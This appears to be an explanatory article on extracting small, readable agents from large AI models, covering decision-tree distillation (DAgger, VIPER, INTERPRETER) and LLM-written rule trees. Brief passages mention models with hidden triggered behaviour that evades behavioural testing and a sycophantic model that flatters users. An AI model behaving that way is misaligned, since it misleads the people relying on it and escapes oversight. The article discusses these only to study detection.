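# Extracting Simple, Understandable Agents from Large AI Models

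## What it means to extract an agent from a model

Agent extraction is the attempt to derive, from a large AI model, a much smaller decision-maker that people can read and predict. The small agent might take over the large model's work, or people might question it, and perhaps bargain with it, as a guide to the large model. Separate fields have worked on parts of this idea, but no deployed system combines them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, copy trained controllers into short lists of rules. Interpretability researchers look for readable structure inside models. Economists infer preferences from choices, and game theorists study when one party can rely on another's commitments.

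### Networks, policies and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear step, and the last layer gives the output. Training sets the weights without anyone writing rules for particular cases. A program scores the network's outputs, works out which way to nudge each weight to improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats this a very large number of times.

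A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. It is written as a function π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. A policy can be as simple as a thermostat's, which fits on one line. An *agent* is a system that applies a policy repeatedly. It takes in the situation, acts, and then responds to the new situation that its action helped to produce, so two agents that differ in one early action may soon face quite different situations.

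A large language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It becomes a *language-model agent* when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model its instructions and a record of the steps so far, then carries out any commands in the reply, such as sending an email or running a search. It adds the results to the record and calls the model again. The agent's policy therefore depends on the weights, the instructions, the tools and the record, so two firms running identical weights can have agents that behave very differently.

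### Why reading the weights is not enough

Anyone with a network's weights and design can run it, but predicting what it will do without running it is hard, even for tiny networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, as a challenge to the field. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy that is deduced from the weights instead of measured on examples. For a ten-weight network that compares two numbers, this method gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC has not yet explained a 432-weight network whose task is to find the second-largest of ten numbers. Its researchers worked out what five of the 16 hidden units compute, but most of the other eleven have too many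 strong connections to analyze in the same way. Researchers can study much larger networks if they accept a looser standard of understanding. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simpler pieces and identified some of the algorithms in them.

AI models can now do some of the work of reading a network's weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any tools, looked at the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and correctly named the game as Breakout. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) replied that the inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that a good human researcher could name most of the games from a heat map of the first layer. Takehi, Teoh and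 colleagues also ran a harder test, closer to what someone dealing with a model would want to know. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that in this test Astra failed all four times to pick out a sycophantic model, one that flatters its user, from the weights alone.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effect of reading a network's weights from the effect of being able to run calculations. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a known relationship in most of them. Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it still found a simple threshold effect, but it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one run of three. With a calculation tool it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it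 did just as well when it could see only the network's predictions. This is encouraging for extraction, since many extraction methods need only the source model's answers. But these networks had 20 inputs, which a script can sweep, while a language model can receive far too many different messages to test them all.

A network's behaviour in practice also depends on its inputs. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) let Astra write analysis programs for small networks but run each network at most 50 times. Astra passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 514 of the 742 in which the answer depended on the network's behaviour on real data that Astra had not seen.

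Watching a model's behaviour instead of reading its weights can also miss things. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a proposal for training language models to read weights, states that current methods cannot easily detect a hidden behaviour unless the observer already has the input that triggers it. For example, a sales model that gives way whenever a buyer mentions bankruptcy will look ordinary in every conversation where bankruptcy doesn't come up.

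### A seller in four rules

Suppose a manufacturer uses a large language model to sell a second-hand milling machine. The model takes in each message from a buyer, along with the machine's service history, the firm's instructions and the prices of similar machines, and it writes a reply. A buyer has no way to work out in advance how it will respond. So the manufacturer offers a short program as the model's simple version:

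1. Open by asking €10,000.
2. Accept any offer of €8,500 or more.
3. If an offer is below €8,500 but higher than the buyer's previous offer, cut the asking price by €500, though never below €8,500.
4. Otherwise, repeat the current asking price.

A buyer can work through the four rules by hand. A first offer of €7,000 leaves the asking price at €10,000. Raising the offer to €7,600 lowers the price to €9,500, repeating €7,600 changes nothing, and offering €8,600 buys the machine. Working through the rules also reveals a weakness, because after the first offer, raising the bid by €1 three times lowers the asking price to €8,500. We can't tell from the rules alone whether the large model has the same weakness or whether reducing it to four rules introduced it.

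The large model here is the *source model*, which many papers call the teacher, the expert or the oracle. The program is the *extracted agent*, a smaller agent derived from the source model and meant to act, answer or bargain as the source would. One way to get such an agent is *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Extraction differs from distillation, according to *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), in that the smaller model must also be more interpretable. To count as readable here, the agent must be *simulatable*, meaning simple enough that a person can work out by hand what it will do. According to studies cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, so an agent made of four hundred rules in plain English would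 probably not be simulatable.

A *surrogate* is any simpler model that stands in for another for stated purposes, and an extracted agent is a surrogate that acts. In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whoever builds a surrogate has to choose which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best surrogate is the one with the smallest average error over those questions. For the seller, the questions might be "what is the reply to this offer?", the form might be four if-then rules, and the error might be the gap in euros between the two asking prices. Even after these choices are made, several incompatible surrogates can fit equally well. If every buyer in the manufacturer's records raised the offer in every round, a program that cuts the price by €500 after each new offer, whatever its size, would match those records exactly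 as well as rule 3 does, but the two would behave differently when a buyer repeats an offer.

Four further terms are easy to confuse. *Capability* is how well an agent performs the task, such as the average price a seller obtains, whether or not the agent resembles the source. *Fidelity* is how closely the extracted agent matches the source, on a stated measure and a stated set of situations. *Representativeness* is whether conclusions drawn from the extracted agent hold for the source in the situations that matter. *Authority* is whether the extracted agent's statements and agreements bind the source. Suppose the four rules reproduce the large model's decision on 95 of 100 past messages, and the five misses are all messages in which the buyer mentioned a cheaper rival. Fidelity on that set is 95%, but a buyer who plans to mention a rival cannot rely on the rules to predict the model's decision.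 Even 100% fidelity would not oblige the manufacturer to honour a price that the program had accepted.

### The 2017 proposal

The name "model extraction", in this sense, comes from interpretability. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, proposed approximating a complex model f by a decision tree T, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input, so that T(x) ≈ f(x). Their method treats f as a black box and needs only the ability to run it. It estimates from the training data what typical inputs look like, generates many new inputs of that kind, labels each one with f's output and grows the tree from the labels. The measure of success, for a model that sorts inputs into classes, is agreement with f on inputs held back for testing:

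fidelity = (number of test inputs x for which T(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs)

One of their source models was a full agent, a policy for the cart-pole problem, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A seven-node decision tree reduced the policy to one rule: push right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The tree earned an estimated reward of 152.3, compared with 200 for the original policy. The rule is lopsided because the cart starts by drifting left, so training hardly explored the states in which it moves right. The researchers discovered this by watching a simulation.

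In the same experiments, two trees with similar fidelity differed greatly in capability. With 31 nodes, the tree from the new method chose the same action as the source in 86.8% of test cases and earned a reward of 190. A tree of the same size from a standard learning algorithm, using only the original training points, agreed in 83.8% of cases and earned 35.6. The rewards presumably differed so much because some disagreements let the pole fall and others hardly matter. A tree can also closely copy a source that is only moderately accurate. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), a longer companion paper by the same researchers, extracted a tree from a model that classified prostate-cancer data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.749 against the truth, while the tree scored 0.900 against the model.

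The 2017 proposal uses the extracted tree, T, only for inspection. People study T to find faults in the original model, f, and then deploy f to keep its better performance. Using the small model to act, or to represent the large one, goes beyond this proposal.

### Near neighbours

Suppose the sales model turns down €8,200 and software reports that the size of the offer weighed most in the refusal. That explains one decision, but it gives the buyer little idea how the model would respond to €8,300 with immediate payment. As Bastani and colleagues observed, anyone relying on such explanations has to check every decision separately. An extracted agent has to respond to offers that nobody has made yet.

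A small neural network that copies the sales model would be an agent, possibly a very good one. But its small size alone would not make it readable, as ARC's 432-weight network shows.

Tools that only report facts are different again, because they leave the choice of action to somebody else. Examples are a program that looks up the prices of similar machines and one that estimates how likely the source is to accept €8,300. Such tools may well help in building an extracted agent, but the agent itself must choose the next move.

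Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish transparency, where people understand the model directly, from explainability, where an algorithm produces an account of the model, usually after the fact. They warn that such accounts can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. An extracted agent can provide either transparency or explainability. If the four-rule program sells the machine in place of the large model, the agent is transparent. If the large model still does the selling and the program is used to explain it, the program is an after-the-fact account, and the warning applies.

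### The argument in four premises

The case for dealing with a large model through an extracted agent runs as follows.

1. The source is too opaque for people to deal with it directly in confidence.
2. People can derive from it a smaller agent that they understand.
3. That agent matches the source where it matters.
4. For agreements, whatever the extracted agent agrees to binds the source.

If all four hold, people can deal with the source through the extracted agent, and with good reason for their confidence.

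Opaque weights alone would not establish premise 1. Buyers deal confidently with human salespeople, whose brains nobody can read, largely because they can rely on reputation, contracts and courts. A defender of the premise would have to show that, for the dealings in question, too much remains unpredictable even after testing the source, keeping a record of its conduct and insuring against its mistakes.

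Premise 2 needs a procedure that turns the source, or just its answers, into an agent that is about the size of the four rules and can still do the job. It also needs evidence about readers, because an agent that looks simple to its designers may not be simple to anyone else. Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and gave them tasks such as finding what change in a patient's data would alter a prediction. A buyer of milling machines would be a harder test, since they probably lack that background.

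For premise 3, someone has to specify which situations matter. Past records are a poor guide, because the list must include situations that have not come up yet and ones that a buyer might create on purpose after studying the rules. Premise 3 also requires a measure of error that counts a €2,000 mistake as worse than a €20 one, and tests of representativeness that go beyond average agreement. The match must also hold when the source changes, since a new version of the model or a new line in its instructions can change the seller's behavior so that the four rules no longer describe it.

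Premise 4 needs a different kind of support, because a match between the program and the large model helps predict what the large model will do but doesn't commit anyone to the program's agreements. The manufacturer might make that commitment by signing a contract to honour any price the program accepts, or by installing software that stops the large model from going back on one. It could do this even if the program hardly resembled the large model, and a program that resembled it perfectly could still lack any such commitment.

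Some uses need only part of the argument. A manufacturer that retires the large model and sells through the four rules alone needs a readable program that sells well, and it no longer matters to the buyer whether the program resembles the model. A safety inspector who studies the rules to learn how the large model behaves needs the program to match the model, but doesn't need it to have the power to make agreements. Bargaining with the large model through the program is the most demanding use, at least for a buyer who also cares how the model later arranges delivery, handles complaints and interprets the warranty.

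## Copying a trained policy into a decision tree or program

The most direct way to get a small agent from a large one is to record what the source does in many situations and fit a small model to the record. In the simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, the small model, or student, learns only from situations that the source got into. That may be good enough for a model that sorts medical records, because a wrong answer about one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next. But an agent's actions do affect what comes next, so behaviour cloning can fail badly when a mistake leads the student into situations it never learned from.

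### How small errors compound

If a student picks the source's action 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of matching the source for 10 steps in a row and about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of matching it for 100. To have a 90% chance of matching for 100 steps, the student would need to agree about 99.9% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because one wrong action may put the student in a situation that the training data don't cover, where another error is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, the student learned to steer from a human driver and kept falling off the track even after training on more laps. The driver's laps were similar and contained few recoveries.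 In Super Mario Bros., the student learned from a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, and the student often got stuck against obstacles.

The theory gives a worst case. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the student's error rate in the situations that the source visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(student) ≤ J(source) + T²ε

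The square arises because the student makes about Tε mistakes on average, and each can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows 100 units of extra cost, which is as bad as failing at every step. Some real problems are this bad, though not all. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own last output as the next input. With the same error rate and number of steps, the formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give one.

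Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth when the source's policy is deterministic and the student's class, meaning all the policies the student could express, includes the source's policy. Their version scores the student by the probability it gave to the source's actual action. A tree with seven nodes can hardly ever meet the second condition, because it would have to express exactly what a neural network does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines the error that remains as *misspecification error*, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove.

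Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that task length also matters when the student's class contains a policy close to the source but not the source itself. Training on step-by-step errors can then produce a policy much further from the source than the closest one available, by a factor that grows with the number of steps. One of their examples of this mismatch is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student, which agent extraction does on purpose.

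### DAgger: letting the student make the mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student acts, and the source labels the situations that result.

1. Run the source and record each situation together with the source's action.
2. Train a student on the record.
3. Run the student. In every situation it reaches, ask the source what it would do there.
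4. Add those situations and answers to the record, and train a new student on all of it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the student that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the source can choose some of the actions in step 3, because a poor student spends time in situations that a better one would never reach. In the kart game, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track after 15 rounds, with about 1,000 data points per round. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

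The guarantee for DAgger, given enough rounds and data, is

J(student) ≤ J(source) + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the source takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate ε is now that of the best policy in the student's class, measured on the situations that the students got into. If the source can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds 1 unit of cost plus the constant, instead of 100 units.

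This guarantee is weak in two cases. If one mistake can lose all the remaining reward, as when the pole falls in cart-pole, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again. If the student's class is too small to contain a close match to the source, ε stays high however many rounds DAgger runs.

### VIPER: weighting situations by the cost of a mistake

When DAgger trains on simple agreement, it treats every disagreement alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER, which extracts decision trees. (Osbert Bastani had also co-written the 2017 proposal.) Its loss for a policy π in a state s, meaning a situation as the agent's inputs describe it, is

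ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

V(s) is the total future reward if the source acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and the source acts from then on. The loss is therefore zero when the student picks the source's action, and otherwise it is the reward lost by deviating once. The expected loss, summed over the states the student visits, equals the source's expected total reward minus the student's.

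Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor. The source policy walks left almost to the end, then steps down to collect a prize. A policy that always goes left agrees with the source everywhere except at that last turn, but collects nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but collects a slightly smaller prize at the other end. The always-left policy scores better when disagreements are counted, while the always-right policy scores better under VIPER's loss.

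VIPER collects data as DAgger does, by running the latest tree and having the source label the states it visits. Before training the next tree, it draws a new training set from the record, choosing each state with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is how much the worst possible action would cost there. It passes this set to CART, a standard program that grows a tree by repeatedly picking the question that best separates the actions. After the last round VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover the tree-growing step, which Bastani and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

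If the source outputs action probabilities but no values, VIPER replaces Q with log π(a | s), the logarithm of the source's probability for the action. This measures the source's confidence, which reflects how much a mistake would reduce future reward only if the source's training linked the two.

The milling machine seller illustrates the effect of resampling. For each kind of message, the source either accepts the offer or holds out for more. The figures below are invented, and the values are expected proceeds in euros.

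| Buyer's message | Messages per 100 | Source's choice | V(s) | Q(s, other choice) | Cost of a mistake | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers €8,200, no rival | 50 | hold | 8,500 | 8,200 | 300 | 32% |
| Offers €8,200, mentions a rival | 5 | accept | 8,200 | 5,200 | 3,000 | 32% |
| Offers €8,600, no rival | 40 | accept | 8,600 | 8,560 | 40 | 3% |
| Offers €8,600, mentions a rival | 5 | accept | 8,600 | 5,600 | 3,000 | 32% |

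The last column is the number of messages times the cost of a mistake, divided by the total for all rows. For the first row, that is 50 × 300 = 15,000 out of 46,600.

Suppose the tree can have only one test. A tree that tests whether the offer is above €8,500 matches the source on 95 of 100 messages. Its five misses are the low offers from buyers who mentioned a rival, and they cost 5 × €3,000 = €15,000. A tree that accepts if the buyer mentioned a rival and holds out otherwise matches on only 60 messages, but its 40 misses cost 40 × €40 = €1,600. Trained on the original messages, CART would split on the offer. On the resampled messages, the offer tree is wrong 32% of the time and the rival tree only 3%, so CART would split on whether the buyer mentioned a rival.

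A weakness of the cheaper tree is that any buyer who reads it will mention a rival. The table's values describe buyers who have not seen the rules, and VIPER's weights are only as reliable as those values.

### What VIPER's trees achieved

In 2018 these were strong results for decision trees, which earlier methods had struggled to train even for cart-pole.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Source's score |
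|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving to the right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores on the first three tasks are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, the trained policy took images as input, but the tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score on Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER's.

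Only the smallest of these trees, the one for cart-pole, is clearly simulatable, because it contains a single test. Nobody could keep the Pong tree's 769 nodes in mind while playing. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that software could check them, and they checked three properties.

*Correctness* in toy Pong meant never missing the ball. The game's physics and the tree both consist of linear pieces, so the researchers could write them as one large logical formula and have a solver, Z3, search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Either adding one node at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the problem, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired system never loses. The original network did not fail from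 that starting position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. The researchers could not rule out other faults in the network. For the cart-pole tree, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics.

*Stability* means that the system settles at its target from any nearby starting point. Neither the neural network for cart-pole nor the tree extracted from it was stable, even though both had perfect scores. The researchers therefore extracted another three-node tree from a conventional controller instead of a neural network, and proved that this tree was stable near the target. The proof is not evidence that extraction from neural networks works, although it is sometimes taken as such.

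*Robustness* means that small changes in the inputs do not change the action. For the Atari Pong tree, computing the exact margin, or how far the inputs can change before the action does, took under three seconds at each of five random states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the same states on a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

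All of these proofs are about the trees. If the source policy is still the one used, a proof about the tree applies to it only where the two are known to agree. The toy Pong fault shows that a tree can have the same perfect score as its source and still behave differently.

### Programs that people can edit

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that people cannot follow trees as large as VIPER's. Their method, INTERPRETER, limits the size of the tree and converts it into a short Python program of if-else statements. So that a small tree can do more, the method allows each test to compare two inputs. For example, the tree can check whether a ball is above a paddle by subtracting one height from the other, whereas a standard tree can only compare one height at a time with a fixed number and needs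 many such tests. INTERPRETER also discards inputs that never change, which reduces the number of inputs from 172 to 54 in the submarine game Seaquest.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the neural policies they were copied from on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. They also matched the original policies on two simulated robots, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. Extraction took a few minutes on one ordinary processor. Kohler and colleagues did not find the size advantage over DAgger that the VIPER paper had reported. On the standard version of Pong, trees of equal size did about equally well with either method. They suggest that their richer questions or their different way of limiting tree size may explain the discrepancy.

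The programs are easy to change. In Seaquest the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for collecting them, so neither the source nor the extracted program brought them to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver is aboard. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. An edit like this makes the program a better replacement for the source but a less accurate description of it, because the source still leaves the divers behind.

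The Pong program had a different flaw. One of its six questions used the opponent's height instead of the ball's, and in normal play the two are 99.9% correlated. Replacing that one variable name let the program keep playing well against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. The source policy may not have shared this flaw, because with inputs this closely correlated, a tree could use the opponent's height even if the source relied on the ball. Other work, however, has found neural policies that do rely on the opponent's position.

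Kohler and colleagues also extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, and it matched the rule 100% of the time in simulation. The expert's rule gives three doses, on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program uses five tests, two of which subtract the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. A reader would need some effort to work out the simple schedule from these tests, so a short program with perfect fidelity isn't necessarily a clear explanation. In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy as easier to interpret than three rivals, but such ratings don't measure whether people can predict what a program will do.

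A richer vocabulary can also help a program work in new settings. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, extracted rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, for a game in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The rules refer to relations, such as which direction leads to the key. Nine rules extracted on an 8×8 grid scored 0.947 on a 6×6 grid and 0.988 on a 16×16 grid. Decision trees that used cell coordinates scored zero on every grid size except the one they came from. The nine rules are only part of the agent, because they call a routine, supplied by the researcher, that finds the shortest path around the walls.

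Garrido-Merchán's method then edits the rules automatically, keeping a change only if it raises the expected reward. In a smaller game with 16,944 possible states, where software can compute that reward exactly, the edited program beat a source policy with limited training in all 15 runs. Results from the same game also support VIPER's idea of measuring how much reward each disagreement loses. A guarantee based on the reward actually lost was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one that assumed the worst for each disagreement.

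### Formulas for evolved creatures

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, November 2026) trained a neural network to do the extraction itself. The source policies belong to simulated creatures that live on a grid, eat grass and reproduce with mutations. Each creature has a network of 300 weights that turns 11 inputs (nearby grass and creatures, its own energy and its age) into one of five actions: move in one of four directions or stay put. These networks evolved, without being trained for a goal, because creatures that found more food lived longer and had more offspring.

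The extractor is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 5.4 million weights. It reads 64 examples of a creature's inputs and actions and writes a formula of at most 30 symbols. Its training data consisted of 450,100 random formulas with examples of what each one does, and included no creatures. The researchers tested it on 243 creatures, chosen from more than 5.6 million for long life and sensible, varied behaviour. The extractor took 0.63 seconds per creature in its fastest setting, and its formulas agreed with the creatures' networks more often, on average, than those from a genetic algorithm that had 45 minutes for each.

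One creature's formula, from a preliminary experiment, was

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

where argmax picks the position of the largest value, and the four positions stand for left, up, right and down. The creature moves towards the most grass in three directions until its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass readings, and then it goes down. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs, or 99.4%.

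This formula is a compact account of 300 weights, but it was tested on sets of random numbers between 0 and 1, which don't resemble the inputs a creature receives during its life. Random numbers will almost never describe a creature with no grass in sight, for example, which may be when the choice of direction matters most. Even if the 99.4% held throughout life and errors were independent, the chance of matching the creature for all 434 steps that it lived would be only about 8%. A better test would let the formula control a creature, as DAgger lets the student act, and compare that creature's life with the original's.

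### What these methods depend on

The successes share three conditions, each hard to do without. The tasks have few inputs (four for cart-pole, seven for VIPER's Pong and eleven for the grid creatures), and people understand what each input means. A simulator can replay every task thousands of times with little computation. The method can also query the source policy as often as it needs to, which is about 100,000 times for INTERPRETER's usual settings.

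If a task doesn't come with a short list of meaningful inputs, someone has to create one. INTERPRETER got the positions of the ball and the paddle from separate software that read the game's memory. Kohler and colleagues point out that if this software leaves out the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, no rule can use the oxygen level. A long list of inputs can require a very large number of rules. Suppose each of d inputs is divided into B intervals, and the source policy's boundary between two actions runs at an angle to the input axes, so that it depends on a combination of inputs. Garrido-Merchán proved that a list of simple threshold rules must then grow at least in proportion to Bᵈ⁻¹. With ten intervals, Bᵈ⁻¹ is 1,000 for four inputs and 10 million for eight.

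*DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER matched the neural policy it copied on cart-pole but scored lower on two other tasks. On LunarLander, a landing task with eight inputs, VIPER scored 164 and the neural policy scored 283. On a key-and-door task, they scored 0.55 and 0.97. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to tasks with few inputs.

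Without a simulator, nobody can run a half-trained student to see which situations it reaches. The manufacturer of the milling machine has records of past negotiations, but it can't bring those buyers back to bargain with a student that makes mistakes. It could train on the records alone, which brings back the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, or it could simulate buyers, in which case the student learns to bargain with simulated buyers rather than real ones. If the source doesn't answer new queries, DAgger can't complete its third step.

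A less ambitious method describes the source's behavior from only one starting point. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) simulate the source many times from a given state and group the results into a tree of the actions it is likely to take next, with a probability for each branch. On a simulated task of choosing the order in which cities get vaccines, following the tree lowered the score by 1.6%. The tree also showed that the source started with the cities where more people could still catch the disease, rather than the most heavily infected ones. The method still requires a simulator and the source itself, which chooses at each step among the options the tree allows.

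A language model that bargains in free text has none of these conveniences ready-made, because its input is a whole conversation, it deals with human buyers, and every query costs money.

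## Turning a language-model agent into readable rules

A decision tree for cart-pole tests four numbers, but the model that sells the milling machine reads a whole conversation. Before anyone can write rules for it, someone has to decide which facts to take from the text, such as the latest offer, the one before it, and whether the buyer has mentioned a rival. If a second language model extracts these facts, people can read the rules but not how that model picks the facts out of the text.

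A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message differently on different runs. This makes fidelity harder to measure. Suppose the sales model accepts a certain offer 80% of the time. Two runs of the model will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that always accepts will agree with the model 80% of the time, more often than a second run would, but it doesn't show that the model refuses the offer 20% of the time.

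Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured this variation in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. Its 200 traders all run on a DeepSeek model, which writes an analysis for each trader every day and then decides what to buy or sell. The researchers reran the model about 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions. When they kept the recorded analysis, a new run made the same choice 93.7% of the time. When the model had to write a new analysis first, the figure fell to 78.6%. A copy that agrees with the records 79% of the time is therefore about as consistent as the source when the source writes a new analysis, but much less consistent than the source when it reuses the recorded one.

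Language models can also help with extraction by writing the candidate rules. CART, the program that built VIPER's trees, can only choose among tests on the inputs it receives. A language model can write a program that stores information from earlier steps, or suggest a rule based on text about haggling in its training data. A rule can sound sensible without describing the source, so the candidates need checking.

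### Asking the model to write down its strategy

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Co-π-tree, a method that has OpenAI's GPT-4o write rules for playing Overcooked-AI. In this game, two cooks share a kitchen and can't talk to each other. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Earlier language-model agents for this game queried the model before each action, which is slow. Co-π-tree uses the model only to write and revise the rules.

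1. GPT-4o receives the rules of the game, a list of six allowed actions and a few worked examples. It writes a tree that predicts what the partner is about to do.
2. It writes a second tree that picks the agent's own action, given the scene and the prediction.
3. It translates both trees into a Python function.
4. The function plays with a partner, while a log records each scene, the chosen action and whether the prediction was right.
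5. GPT-4o reads the log, identifies the branch that did the most damage and proposes a change to it.
6. The cycle runs ten times. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well.

In one run, the first tree sent the agent for a dish whenever soup was ready, even if a pot still needed onions. The revised tree sends it for a dish only when no pot needs onions. This change and two other repairs raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7.

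The finished agent has nine rules for predicting the partner and about a dozen for choosing an action. A typical prediction rule is that a partner who has just picked up an onion will put it in a pot. A person could work through the rules by hand, but would need to know which ones take priority. For example, when soup is ready, the pots are full and the partner already seems to be fetching a dish, an empty-handed agent should pick up an onion under one rule and fetch a second dish under another.

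Zhang and colleagues tested Co-π-tree in five kitchens, in both player roles, with partners it had not practised with. It scored higher than all eight rival methods in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and role. Two of the rivals query a language model during play, and Co-π-tree beat both in nine combinations, with 77.7% fewer queries and 97.1% less delay per decision.

These results show how well the tree plays, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it picks the action that GPT-4o would have picked in the same scene, so its fidelity is unknown. There is also reason to expect the two to differ, because GPT-4o never plays the game in this method. The tree starts as GPT-4o's advice on how to play, and ten rounds of keeping whatever scores well can take the rules far from what the model itself would do. If the manufacturer used this method, it might get a program that sells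 machines at good prices, but a buyer couldn't assume that the large model bargains in the same way.

The method did worst in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass ingredients across a counter that separates them. In one of the two roles, it scored 35.6, while the best rival scored 61.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the tree adapting to the handover habits of the partner it trained with, since a new partner may leave the onions at a different moment. With AI partners, a version that chose its actions without using its prediction about the partner did better than the full version in six of the ten combinations. With 20 human volunteers, the full version had the highest average in every kitchen, but the researchers compared it only with simplified versions of itself. They left out one of the language-model agents because it responded too slowly for live play.

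As with the Atari programs, much of the agent is not in the rules. The researchers chose the six actions and the list of facts about the scene, and separate software plans the route to the onions.

### Inferring rules from what the model does

One can treat a model as a black box and look for a program that gives the same answers, instead of asking the model for its strategy. In the Stanford course project *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to do this by experiment. The model starts with only the input and output types of a hidden function. It chooses some inputs, receives the outputs, writes a Python program that might explain them, and then chooses more inputs to test the program. It has up to five turns, and its reward in training is the share of test cases that its last program gets right.

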